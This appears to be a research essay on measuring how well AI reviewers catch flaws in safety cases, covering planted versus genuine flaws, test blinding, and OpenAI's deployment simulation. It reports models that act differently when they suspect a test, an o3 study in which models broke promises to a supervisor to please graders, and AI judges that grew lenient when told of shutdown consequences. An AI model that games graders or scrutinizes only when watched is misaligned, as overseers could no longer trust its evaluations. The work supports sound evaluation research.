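Steering might let a tester estimate b, the reviewer's ordinary catch rate, from test material. The tester would steer the reviewer towards real use and count how many planted flaws it still caught. If the catch rate fell and the reviewer did as well as before on unrelated tasks, suspicion would be a plausible explanation for the higher rate without steering. An unchanged catch rate would be much less informative, because the steering might not have removed the suspicion.

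In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judges that evaluation awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour, though it considers the trend worth watching. This fits the mixed results from other researchers. But Anthropic's judgement is about the behaviours it tests, and suspicion may affect how a model reviews a safety case quite differently.

### From actors to reviewers

In many of these experiments, a model that suspects a test only has to refrain from an action. It needs no extra skill to leave the sandbox alone or decline to pour the bleach, but a reviewer who suspects a planted flaw still has to find it.

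In 73% of the unsafe episodes with Alt's robots, the model flagged the danger and then went ahead anyway. A reviewer that flagged the same hazard would have been credited with catching it. If suspecting a test makes such a model act more safely, most of the change may be in its willingness to refuse, which has no obvious counterpart in a catch rate. The closest equivalent is a reviewer's threshold for reporting a doubt it already has.

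Suspicion could also affect a reviewer in ways these experiments don't measure. A model can spend more of its reasoning on a suspicious passage or make checks that referees often skip, which could considerably raise the catch rate for flaws it has the skill to find. Experiments that tell AI judges what will happen as a result of their verdicts are closer to a reviewer's situation, but they vary the consequences of a verdict, not the suspicion that a flaw was planted.

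The direction of the effect should be easier to predict for a reviewer than for a robot, because a reviewer who suspects a planted flaw can be fairly sure that the tester wants it reported. DeepSeek had to guess whether its tester wanted obedience or a refusal, and it guessed wrong.

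## Could an AI reviewer scrutinize only the planted flaws?

To scrutinize only the planted flaws, an AI reviewer would need those flaws to carry some trace of how the tester made them, such as an abrupt contradiction or a comment that doesn't fit the surrounding code. The reviewer must also detect that trace, and its effort or readiness to report a flaw must depend on it. If any condition fails, the reviewer won't treat the planted flaws differently, although they may still be easier to find.

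A model can come to meet the conditions through training or suspicion. If developers train a model on planted flaws, or pick the model that catches the most of them, the resulting reviewer may be especially good at finding that kind of flaw without having any belief about tests. A suspicious model infers from the trace that someone is testing it, and then looks harder or reports doubts it would otherwise have left out.

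Strictly speaking, only the suspicion route is selective scrutiny. The training route makes planted flaws easier to find, but only for the reviewer being tested. A tester who tried the flaws on people or a different model might find that they are as hard to spot as genuine ones and wrongly conclude that the test was fair.

### A changed date and a missing experiment

Suppose a developer claims in a safety case that its new model can't help an amateur break into a company's network. The main evidence is an evaluation from May, a month after the developer last updated the model. A tester plants a flaw by changing "May" to "March" in one sentence. The text now implies that the developer evaluated an outdated version. It also contradicts an appendix that lists the evaluation runs by date, so a reviewer can catch the flaw by comparing the two dates.

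The same safety case also has a genuine flaw. The evaluators gave the model one attempt at each task, with a short instruction and no software tools. A determined attacker would give it tools, rewrite the instruction and let it try many times. The evaluation never drew out the model's full ability, so the model's failures are weak evidence that it can't do the tasks. Every sentence in the safety case is accurate and consistent with the others, so to find the flaw, the reviewer has to think of an experiment the developer didn't run.

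A reviewer that is good at finding contradictions may catch a changed date but miss other kinds of flaws. Suppose it catches 90% of contradictions and 10% of missing experiments. If the tester plants only contradictions, the reviewer scores 90%. But if one in five genuine flaws is a contradiction and the rest are missing experiments, it catches only 26% of the genuine flaws.

Suspicion could produce the same figures. A reviewer might catch 26% of flaws of both kinds in ordinary work and 90% when it suspects a test. If it recognized every planted flaw, the tester would record 90% for this reviewer too. The tester can't tell from the catch rate whether a narrow skill or extra effort produced it, but the two cases need different remedies. Disguising the test better would lower the suspicious reviewer's score towards 26%, but it would not change the score of the reviewer that is only good at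 contradictions. For that reviewer, the tester would have to plant other kinds of flaw.

### Why testers plant contradictions

Testers often plant contradictions because they provide a reliable answer key. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors, nearly all of them contradictions, in 55 conference papers. Some made a number in the abstract disagree with the results, and others reversed a conclusion that the rest of the text supported. The conflicting evidence stayed in the paper, so a reviewer could always, in principle, find the error.

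The two models that Alharbi tested differed even on this one kind of flaw. When they read only the text of the papers, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of the altered numbers and Qwen2.5-VL-72B caught 1%. Neither model noticed any of the errors that reversed a trend.

Other benchmarks have rules that tend to exclude flaws like the missing experiment. *FLAWS* (2025) used language models to plant more than 13,000 errors in 623 papers, with each error meant to undermine a key claim. The instructions required every error to be detectable from the text alone. An evaluation's failure to draw out a model's full ability would probably not qualify, because noticing that flaw takes some knowledge of what other evaluators do.

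Scoring rules can have the same effect. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) credited a reviewer with a catch only if its comment quoted roughly the passage that had been altered. This avoids crediting vague complaints, but a missing experiment has no passage to quote. The best system caught 71.6% of the planted errors overall, with about 85% of those in experimental design and 47% of small changes to equations.

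A flaw planted by deleting text is closer to the missing experiment. In one of the psychology papers that Litvak altered, the deleted text included the authors' disclosures about registering their plans in advance and their statement that they had reported every measure. Without it, readers can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the one that worked. No system raised this. A deletion may still leave a gap that a careful reader can notice, whereas the safety case in the example reads smoothly because nothing was removed from it.

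Some evidence also suggests that AI reviewers concentrate on problems in specific parts of a paper. Nguyen and colleagues compared three AI systems with the human reviewers of 70 papers. People wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of the comments about a paper as a whole, such as its scope or novelty. Novelty isn't a safety concern, and the systems may have been following a different standard for what a review should contain. But if AI reviewers neglect broad questions in safety cases too, a test made of small contradictions will overstate how well they review.

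### Whether planted flaws carry a trace

Some planted flaws are easy to recognize. *BuggyMLE* (2026) rates the realism of planted bugs in machine-learning code from 1 to 5. The least realistic are open sabotage with an invented comment to justify it. The most realistic look like honest mistakes, such as a program that outputs the sort order of its predictions instead of their ranks. A reviewer that had learned to distrust odd comments would catch the sabotage without understanding the program.

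The code surrounding a planted flaw can also reveal it. Benchmarks for security review often create a vulnerable change by reversing a later repair. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, point out that such a change centres on the code that the repair fixed. The original change, in which a programmer introduced the vulnerability by accident, often includes unrelated edits. A reversed repair therefore shows a reviewer roughly where to look, even if the reviewer doesn't detect that the change is artificial.

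Yang and colleagues avoided this by finding 265 original changes that introduced vulnerabilities in software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Eight language models identified between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues didn't also test the models on reversed fixes for the same flaws, so their results don't show how much the narrower focus helps models find them.

People often can't tell carefully made artificial bugs from real ones. *SWE-Synth* (2025) showed 11 Python programmers a mix of real bugs and bugs written by a language model. Of their 377 answers, 55% were right, and they recognized only 45% of the artificial bugs, slightly worse than guessing. In a similar study, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the two apart.

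A language model may still notice patterns that people miss. Each tester's method tends to produce recurring patterns, and a model can learn them from many examples. When Nguyen and colleagues audited how their error-writing model chose passages to alter, they found that it modestly favored longer equations. A human reviewer would be unlikely to notice this, and it would be a weak clue on its own, but a model trained on thousands of planted errors could use several such clues at once.

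### CriticGPT and training on planted bugs

CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from its GPT-4 family of models, is an early example of a reviewer that learned mostly from planted flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes how contractors added subtle bugs to code written by ChatGPT. They were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three tries. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

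The researchers tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on genuine ones that a person had already noticed in ChatGPT's answers. On the genuine bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, so the training carried over to flaws nobody had planted.

The basic version of CriticGPT had a larger advantage over ordinary ChatGPT on planted bugs than on genuine ones. McAleese and colleagues report that it had learned not to report many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Training would produce this pattern even if the model had no belief about tests, because raters had rewarded it for catching the kinds of bug that contractors plant.

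Directly comparing the reviewer's catch rates on planted and genuine bugs would have been misleading. The genuine bugs were less severe and easier for people to find, since someone had already found every one of them. A reviewer with no bias towards planted bugs could therefore catch a larger share of the genuine bugs, and this difference could hide a real bias towards planted ones.

McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, so the planted bugs evidently had no trivial giveaway, but performance improved smoothly with size. The critics didn't depend entirely on recognizing altered code. They still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time in the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong.

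Training on artificial bugs had already caused problems for simpler software. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes bug detectors that scored over 90% on artificial test sets, while fewer than 10% of their warnings about real software were correct. The paper attributes this to the mismatch between artificial and real bugs. But the two figures measure different things, and the rarity of real bugs could explain much of the gap. If one piece of code in 100 has a bug, a detector that catches 90% of bugs and wrongly flags 10% of sound code will be right in only about 8% of its warnings.

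As a remedy, the paper proposes finishing the training on real bugs. Making the artificial ones more realistic may also help. *RXSynth* (2026) cites work in which a detector trained on a small set of artificial bugs, chosen because they resembled real ones, performed better than one trained on a larger unfiltered set.

### Recent comparisons of planted and genuine flaws

Since 2025, researchers have tested AI reviewers on many sets of planted flaws and a smaller number of genuine ones, but have rarely compared the two. The table shows two studies that did. In the hardware study by Mahmud, reviewers judged the same designs with accidental and planted bugs. In *DataTrace* (2026), AI agents had to find the cause of a failure in a data-processing system, and the table shows how often their first answer was right.

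| Reviewer | Planted flaws found | Genuine flaws found |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve models reviewing hardware code | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5 tracing data failures | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini tracing data failures | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini tracing data failures | 11% | 10% |

Ten of Mahmud's twelve models missed fewer planted bugs than accidental ones, but two of the three models in *DataTrace* did far better on genuine failures than on planted ones. The *DataTrace* figures are uncertain because they come from only ten genuine incidents, which each model tried twice. They still add to the evidence that planted flaws aren't always easier to find.

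Neither study shows whether the models recognized any of the flaws as planted. Mahmud also checked whether reviewers gave the right reason when they flagged a faulty design in the main test set. Overall, they did so in 94% of cases, but Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs and explained the fault correctly in only 41%. A reviewer that reacted to a trace without understanding the flaw would show the same pattern, so a test that scores only the verdict of "correct" or "faulty" overstates such a reviewer's ability.

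For scientific papers, the usual compromise is to use real flaws to measure how many of the reviewer's complaints are correct and planted flaws to measure how many flaws it catches. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked 316 complaints that an AI tool had made about 60 published papers and confirmed 263 of them (83%) as genuine mistakes. To estimate how many mistakes the tool had missed, the researchers planted 90, and it caught 60% of them.

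Studies of mathematical proofs are also hard to combine. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) planted single-line errors in real proofs, such as changing "closed interval" to "open interval", and found that models detected far fewer of them in longer proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) used proofs in which language models had made their own mistakes. For only 56% of the flawed proofs did its best verifier both reject the proof and give an explanation that matched the experts'. The two studies used different proofs, models and scoring, so their results might differ for reasons other than whether the errors were planted.

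There seems to be no published comparison of planted and genuine flaws in safety cases. One obstacle is deciding what counts as a genuine flaw. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes an earlier study in which two safety experts agreed only weakly about the quality of objections that a language model had raised against a safety case. They would have easily agreed about a planted flaw such as a wrong date. That makes planted flaws convenient to score, but it may also make them unrepresentative of genuine ones.

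### Doing what the grader rewards

The suspicion route works only if the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the tester wants. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's work and the model learns to score higher. These versions had no safety training.

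The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. One copy learned that graders reward finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

A version from late in training broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that graders reward finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that they reward honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the effect of the belief about graders grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a separate set of 14 coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often, on average.

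Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the models because telling the models what the grader wanted could have looked like a trap. In one of their examples, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between a user's and a grader's preferences as a test and submitted the code the user would want.

Good scores on planted flaws can't rule out that an AI reviewer scrutinizes only those flaws. A model that does whatever its grader rewards and a model that does what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. That happens in a planted-flaw test, because the tester rewards reporting the flaws, and an honest reviewer would report them anyway. The two models could still behave differently on ordinary work.

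The experiment shows that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about grading. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer would neglect genuine flaws, since none of the models was reviewing a safety case and the experiment included no planted flaws. A reviewer that believed it was always being graded might also work equally hard on everything.

### What moves an AI judge's verdict

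More direct evidence comes from models that act as judges. *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026) collected 18,240 verdicts by having each of three models label the same 1,520 answers safe or unsafe under four sets of instructions. One set was neutral. The other three added either that low scores would lead to retraining of the model that wrote the answers, that low scores would lead to its permanent shutdown, or that high scores would lead to its release to millions of users.

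All three judges became slightly more lenient on average when they read about the consequences, by 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across the two safety benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-32B had the largest drop on borderline harmful answers. It flagged 33.1% of them under the neutral instructions and 23.3% when it read that high scores would lead to release. On borderline answers from the second benchmark, however, it flagged slightly more with the same instruction, up from 34.9% to 37.2%.

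DeepSeek-R1-32B was the only judge whose written reasoning the researchers could examine. They searched it for words related to the consequences and found none in 4,560 verdicts. A keyword search can miss a paraphrase. Finding no matches at all is also odd, because the search terms included "consequence" and "production", which a model might well use when discussing dangerous chemicals, so the search may not have worked as intended. If it did work, the result suggests that a judge's written reasoning won't always show what influenced its verdict.

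The experiment shows that the framing of a task, and not only the material under review, can change a judge's verdicts, but it doesn't show that judges recognize planted flaws. The added sentence described what would happen to another model, and each judge saw it with every answer in that condition, good or bad, so the judges had no way to single out particular items as tests. The judges also became more lenient, which would lower a catch rate.

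No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether an AI reviewer scrutinizes selectively. Such an experiment would need to show that the reviewer could recognize planted flaws and that it then examined them more closely than equally difficult genuine ones. The studies of CriticGPT, o3 and AI judges each cover part of this, with different models and tasks.

Signs of suspicion would be harder to identify in a reviewer's reasoning than in other models' reasoning. Donnelly and colleagues warn that ordinary reasoning about whether an answer is correct can resemble awareness of an evaluation. A reviewer's job is to reason about errors, checks and standards, so even one that suspects nothing could use a lot of test-related language.

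### If effort is cheap

One reply is that a capable AI reviewer has no need to be selective. A human analyst with a backlog saves time by hurrying through some cases, but a model can read every line with the same care. In Litvak's test, the best system cost about 30 cents a paper. If the reviewer already gives everything its full attention, suspecting a test can't make it read more carefully, so this source of inflation disappears.

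This would help only when a reviewer scrutinizes selectively because it suspects a test. A reviewer that has learned to find mostly contradictions could read every page with equal care and still not notice that an experiment is missing.

Reviewers also don't seem to give everything their full attention by default. Alharbi's two models caught 12.1% of the planted errors when asked for an ordinary review, and 22.2% when the instructions also told them to cross-check the paper's claims. The models evidently had some ability they hadn't been using. But part of the gain may have come from the wording, because the instructions named the checks that would expose the planted contradictions, such as comparing the abstract's numbers with the tables.

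Those models were fairly weak, but more effort also helped a stronger model find genuine errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro on 26 mathematics and computer science papers with 29 known errors that had led to corrections or retractions. The model found 16 of the errors when prompted once, and 26 when used within the tool, which divides each paper into parts and examines them at length. On its own, the model was more likely to accept a complicated mathematical claim without checking it.

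The tool also divides its computing unevenly, based on how dense and complex each part of a paper looks. This is sensible and has nothing to do with tests. But it shows that even a thorough AI reviewer may have to choose where to look hardest, and a suspicious passage could affect that choice.

A reviewer that can check something won't necessarily do so. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer that always retrieves the papers a manuscript cites and compares them with the manuscript's claims. It caught 47% of planted citation errors in astrophysics papers, while Claude Code, which could have looked up the same papers, caught 27%. The two designs also differed in other ways, and the advantage disappeared on machine-learning papers, possibly because the models already knew that literature.

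For some flaws, more effort brings little or no improvement. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that sources with impossible statistics influenced several Claude and Qwen models almost exactly as much as sources with valid ones, whether or not the models reasoned at length first. When Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each design and took the majority, accuracy didn't improve, because the models repeated the same mistakes. Signs of a test can make a model's answers longer without making them better, according to research reviewed in *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025).

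The misses that Yang and colleagues studied are consistent with this. In 68% of them, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the vulnerability but gave the wrong explanation. Extra scrutiny might correct some of these mistakes, but probably not all.

So the reply is partly right. Suspicion can do little to improve detection of flaws that a reviewer already checks for carefully or is unable to find. It can inflate detection rates mainly for flaws that the reviewer could find but ordinarily doesn't look for, and the results from Alharbi and from Jayaram and colleagues suggest that there are many of these.

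Equal effort wouldn't guarantee equal treatment, because a reviewer also decides what to report. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that keeps a log as it works through a paper. It recorded some of the planted errors in its log but left them out of the final review. If a reviewer like this were more willing to report doubts when it suspected a test, its catch rate would rise without any extra effort.

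## How can planted flaws be blinded and mixed with genuine cases?

A tester may never learn whether a reviewer examines suspected tests more closely, but can remove most of the clues that would let the reviewer recognize a test. Forensic laboratories and airports already do this, but they handle a steady stream of similar items. Safety cases are longer and much rarer, and an AI reviewer may have read more about testing than any analyst has, so these precautions need some adapting.

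### Preparing and placing the cases

Before changing "May" to "March" in the safety case about network break-ins, as in the earlier example, a tester has to decide who may know about the change. The people who alter documents should not also assign the reviews, write the AI reviewer's instructions or answer reviewers' questions, because anyone who knows which document is the test may treat it differently. A manager might give it to the best reviewer, and an engineer might ask the AI reviewer to read it more thoroughly.

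At the Houston centre, the quality division reports directly to executive management rather than to laboratory section heads. Since 2017, its case-management software has been able to hide the tests from everyone outside the division. Hundl and colleagues describe some exceptions, in which firearms managers make the fired evidence and judge the results, and drug supervisors assign the tests so that analysts who sit next to each other don't receive similar ones.

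The altered document has to match ordinary ones in format, source and history. Mahmud removed file names and comments that might hint at the answer, and dropped items whose text revealed it. In a safety case, the version number and revision history could also reveal which document was altered. If the tester re-saves only the altered file, its modification date will be newer than all the others.

The rate of planting affects how many flaws the reviewer expects. Houston's 5% target meant 14 toxicology cases and 30 drug cases a month in 2018. Zubeldia and colleagues spread each paper's twelve planted errors over three copies to keep each copy closer to a typical paper. Whether an error was detected did not measurably depend on how severe the other errors in the same copy were. But every altered copy had several errors, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the presence of other errors affected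 detection.

Planting many crude errors can badly distort a review. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026) put 450 errors into 150 papers, some of them absurd sentences unrelated to the subject. When Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro checked the papers in large batches, it found 2.8% of the planted errors. It also invented errors that resembled the planted absurdities, including a "telepathic squirrel".

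Tests should also arrive at irregular times, unlike Houston's consecutively numbered kits. An AI reviewer can compare a document with earlier ones if it keeps notes or reads several in one session, but not if it starts every review afresh.

Test cases have to be retired after use, because reviewers discuss them with each other and AI developers may train new models on old review logs. Publishing the cases also exposes them. Zubeldia and colleagues released their full list of planted errors, which lets others check the work but makes those errors unsuitable for a blind test of any model trained on data from after the release.

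Finally, someone has to withdraw the planted flaws before anyone acts on them. Houston uses only property crimes for its fingerprint tests, because examiners search those prints in the local database, not the state or national ones. In a safety case, a planted flaw could lead a regulator to reject a sound system, or someone could file the altered copy as the original. The planting team therefore needs a clean master copy and a private register of every change. If a planted flaw influenced the overall verdict, a reviewer has to judge the clean version again, because deleting the comment about the flaw would not correct the verdict.

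| Step | Cause of a gap that it reduces |
|---|---|
| Separate the planting team from everyone who handles the review | Recognition |
| Match format, source and history | Recognition |
| Plant at a realistic rate | Expecting flaws |
| Include edited but sound cases | Recognition, when signs of editing give the flaw away |
| Spread the cases over time | Recognition and expecting flaws |
| Retire used cases | Recognition, and planted flaws being easier because the reviewer remembers them |
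| Choose flaws that resemble genuine ones | Planted flaws being easier |
| Withdraw planted flaws before a decision | None, but it protects the decision |

None of these steps stops reviewers from feeling watched. Mixing planted cases with genuine ones makes reviewers feel equally watched on both, so the feeling no longer causes them to treat the two differently. But they may still work harder than they did before the programme began.

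### Edits that leave the argument sound

If every edited passage contains a flaw, a reviewer can do well by looking for signs of editing. To address this, the tester can also edit some passages without adding flaws. A reviewer who reacts to the editing itself will then flag these sound passages, and the tester can count those false alarms.

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) made both damaging and harmless edits to 133 papers. In 391 copies a language model broke the reasoning, for example by rewording a correlation as a cause. Another 540 copies had harmless changes, such as British spelling, minor typing errors or tables moved to the end. The edits were similar in size, averaging 579 characters for the damaging ones and 771 for the harmless ones.

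They gave the copies to AI reviewers built on models from 2023 to 2025. Broken reasoning did not change any reviewer's score, tone or amount of discussion of soundness significantly more than harmless edits did. But the reviews changed a good deal even after harmless edits. For one reviewer, only about a quarter of the points made across its reviews of the original and the harmlessly edited copy appeared in both. A tester who compared only the damaged copies with the originals might have mistaken this instability for a response to the flaws.

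Spelling changes don't disguise a planted flaw well, though, because they look nothing like a rewritten claim. A better control changes the same kind of detail as the flaw. In the network example, the tester could change the evaluation date from May to June everywhere, including in the appendix that lists the runs. The argument would still hold because the model's last update was in April.

Such edits are hard to make in bulk. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026) describes 28 attempts by a language model to rewrite a whole paper without changing its claims. All 28 failed the checks, for example by dropping a hedge or presenting a plan as an achievement. Paragraph edits worked better, and in one part of the study 70.5% of those that could be checked passed. One of the researchers then examined 79 of the accepted rewordings without knowing the AI evaluators' scores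 and judged them all valid.

The unedited text can also contain real flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) treats the original code as free of vulnerabilities, and acknowledges that a model that finds a real one there is penalized for a false alarm. Experts should check at least the complaints about sound edits before anyone counts them as mistakes.

### Where the flaws come from

Disguising planted flaws doesn't help if they are easier to find than genuine ones. How easy they are to find depends on where they come from, and so does the risk that an AI reviewer already knows them.

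| Source | Realism | Risk that an AI reviewer knows the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | Good if specialists copy mistakes they have seen | Low while the flaws stay private |
| Written by a model | Uneven, with possible traces in wording or choice of target | Low for a new flaw, but a reviewer may have learned the style |
| Real past failures | High, but limited to failures that someone noticed | High if the failure is public |
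| Restored from earlier drafts | High, but limited to flaws that someone corrected | Low for private drafts, high for public version histories |

People and models can share the work of planting flaws. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), finance specialists listed mistakes they had seen in real documents, such as conflicting clauses in contracts, and a model then planted examples of them. The types of flaw come from the specialists' experience, but the model still chooses the wording and the place. For software, *RXSynth* describes a related method that reuses patterns of change from real repairs.

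Flaws that a model writes without much guidance may read oddly. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports an audit of 50 contradictions that a model had planted in papers. Human raters judged that 34% didn't fit smoothly with the neighbouring sentences, while only 8% sounded obviously written by AI. *Beyond Imitation* argues that such clues should make the test easier, so a low score still reveals a weakness. That is reasonable if the reviewer doesn't deliberately ignore planted flaws and the flaws aren't unusually subtle.

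Putting a model's flaws beside genuine ones can show whether they are easier to catch. *Tricky²* (2026) adds bugs written by two OpenAI models to programs that already contained human mistakes, and leaves those mistakes in place. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of the whole file will look harder for both kinds, so a difference in catch rates is more likely to come from difficulty than from suspicion, unless the reviewer can tell which bugs were planted.

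Using real failures avoids the need to invent flaws, but collecting them is slow. *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs* (2025) started with papers that their authors had withdrawn from a preprint server, and used the authors' explanations as the answer key. It narrowed 2,190 candidates to 1,225, partly by dropping papers whose errors a reader couldn't have found in the manuscript, such as a bug in the underlying code. A safety reviewer may need to worry about those errors too.

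The answer key for real failures also needs checking. Mahmud found that six of 120 supposedly faulty hardware designs were not faulty and had failed their tests because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs the reviewers had appeared to miss.

The larger worry is that models may remember genuine cases from their training. *BenchChecker* (2026) examines a widely used public set of real software bugs and removes the cases that models had probably seen in training. Most of the top ten systems ran on Anthropic's Claude 4 models, and their success rates fell by 8% to 11% in relative terms. On bugs that would take a programmer one to four hours, every system in the top ten lost more than 20%.

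Exposure to public bugs doesn't always help models much. *DDBench* (2026) also uses public bugs with published repairs, and found no sign that models did better on older bugs or more popular projects. Of 204 successful repairs, 44 shared no lines with the official one.

A tester can disguise a known failure by rewriting it. *CausalRepair* (2026) uses a set of well-known bugs in code that had been rewritten without changing what it does. For a safety case, the tester could rename the system and reword the argument. The tester would also need to rewrite the sound cases, or reviewers could identify the flawed ones by the rewriting.

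Earlier drafts may be the best source of planted flaws for safety cases. A developer's own staff will have corrected overstatements and gaps before the final version, and the tester can put one back. Such a flaw arose naturally and fits the document, but the staff did catch it, so flaws that nobody noticed may be harder to find. A model reviewer may also have seen the text in training. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) points out that in public code, a faulty version may spread to copies of a project before anyone repairs it, so training data may contain the fault more often than the repair. Private drafts avoid this unless the developer trains its models on internal documents.

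### Testing the disguise before use

Before using this material, the tester can show a separate judge pairs of items, one planted and one genuine, in random order and ask which is planted. If the judge is right about half the time, it can't tell them apart. With 100 pairs, chance alone will often move the result by up to 10 percentage points either way, so a small trial can only detect obvious problems.

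A judge that compares planted flaws with sound text can succeed just by finding the flaws, as any good reviewer should. The tester should therefore pair planted flaws with genuine flaws of similar difficulty, and pair edits that introduce no flaw with untouched text. Known genuine flaws are scarce, but the tester can make any number of these flawless edits to check whether editing leaves a trace.

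The result gives a rough idea of how much recognition could inflate a reviewer's score. In the comparison of simulated and real coding sessions by Souly and colleagues, the best judge was right 62% of the time. Under the same normal-curve assumption as before, a reviewer with that ability who suspects 10% of genuine cases would suspect about 20% of planted ones. With the worked example's values for h and b, its score would be about 4 points too high. If the reviewer were right 88% of the time, its score would be about 25 points too high.

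The judges should be at least as capable as the reviewer, and one of them should be the same model as the reviewer in a fresh session, since it will notice whatever the reviewer can notice. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, took this approach with simulated safety tests. At each step, a copy of the model under test criticized several possible next moves by the simulator, and the most realistic one went into the test. The same model then compared finished tests with real conversations.

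| Model under test | Tests judged more real than a real conversation, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

A perfect disguise would score 50%, so even the improved tests were easy to identify. Making the tests more realistic also made them drift from their purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5, whose criticism took the test's specific aim into account only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. The same could happen with planted flaws. Revising an overstated claim to look natural may make it accurate, so someone has to check after the last revision that the flaw is still there.

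### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The main attempt to make tests of models resemble real use came from OpenAI in July 2026. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) built its tests from real conversations. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, removed identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. A new model then wrote the next reply. Automated graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rates they found served as forecasts of the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models.

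To see how recognizable the simulated conversations were, the researchers showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of conversations with real users. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py were typical giveaways. In the real conversations it mislabelled, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

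For simulated conversations, the rate was within a factor of 2.6 of production, so at most about 14%. Two other measures were equally close: how often the model's reasoning mentioned a test, and how often it considered how someone would judge its answer.

If a reviewer suspected as many cases as GPT-5.2 did when asked, and had the h and b of the worked example, its score would be about 42 points too high on the traditional tests and at most 4 points too high on the simulated conversations.

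The forecasts were useful but rough. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, though, it did no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was for using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and few came from using older conversations.

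Those differences are hardest to avoid when a model uses tools. A file or web page may have changed since the original session, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' output in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then had to pick the real continuation of a session from a pair in which the other was simulated.

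With a basic simulator, the judge chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulator could also consult the original session, the code as it stood at the time, past examples of tool output, and read-only versions of network services. The judge and simulator were both GPT-5.4, so a stronger judge, or one from another developer, might still have found differences.

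Simulations are still likely to miss very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has less than a 10% chance of including one. Planting could help because a tester can create a rare flaw on purpose, but a rare flaw is also more likely to look like a test.

The study looked at models as assistants and planted no flaws, so it gives no direct evidence about catch rates. Its ChatGPT data also excluded conversations with attached files, and reviewers would often receive safety cases as attachments. A similar test of an AI reviewer could replay real review requests, including their files and surrounding conversation, and plant flaws in a few of the documents, so that only the flaws would be artificial. This would require many past review requests, which few organizations have for safety cases.

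### Mixing flaws into safety cases

A company that writes four safety cases a year has too few genuine cases to hide its tests among them. At Houston's rate of 5%, it would plant one altered document every five years.

The tester can get more tests by planting flaws in individual sections or claims. If the company produces four safety cases a year, each with 50 claims and supporting evidence, planting flaws in 5% of the 200 claims gives 10 tests. That is still too few to measure the catch rate precisely, because if the reviewer catches 8, the 95% interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

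A tester can give an AI reviewer, unlike a human one, 50 copies of the same safety case, each with one flaw in a different claim, provided that nothing carries over from one session to the next. This keeps the number of planted flaws in each copy realistic and still gives the tester 50 results. Because the results all come from one document, however, they are weaker evidence of how the reviewer would perform on other safety cases than results from 50 flaws in different documents would be.

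Scoring by claim is also fairly simple. Yu and colleagues used safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation, which labels every claim and piece of evidence. They instructed the AI reviewer to give the label of the item each objection would defeat. A tester could compare those labels with the list of planted flaws.

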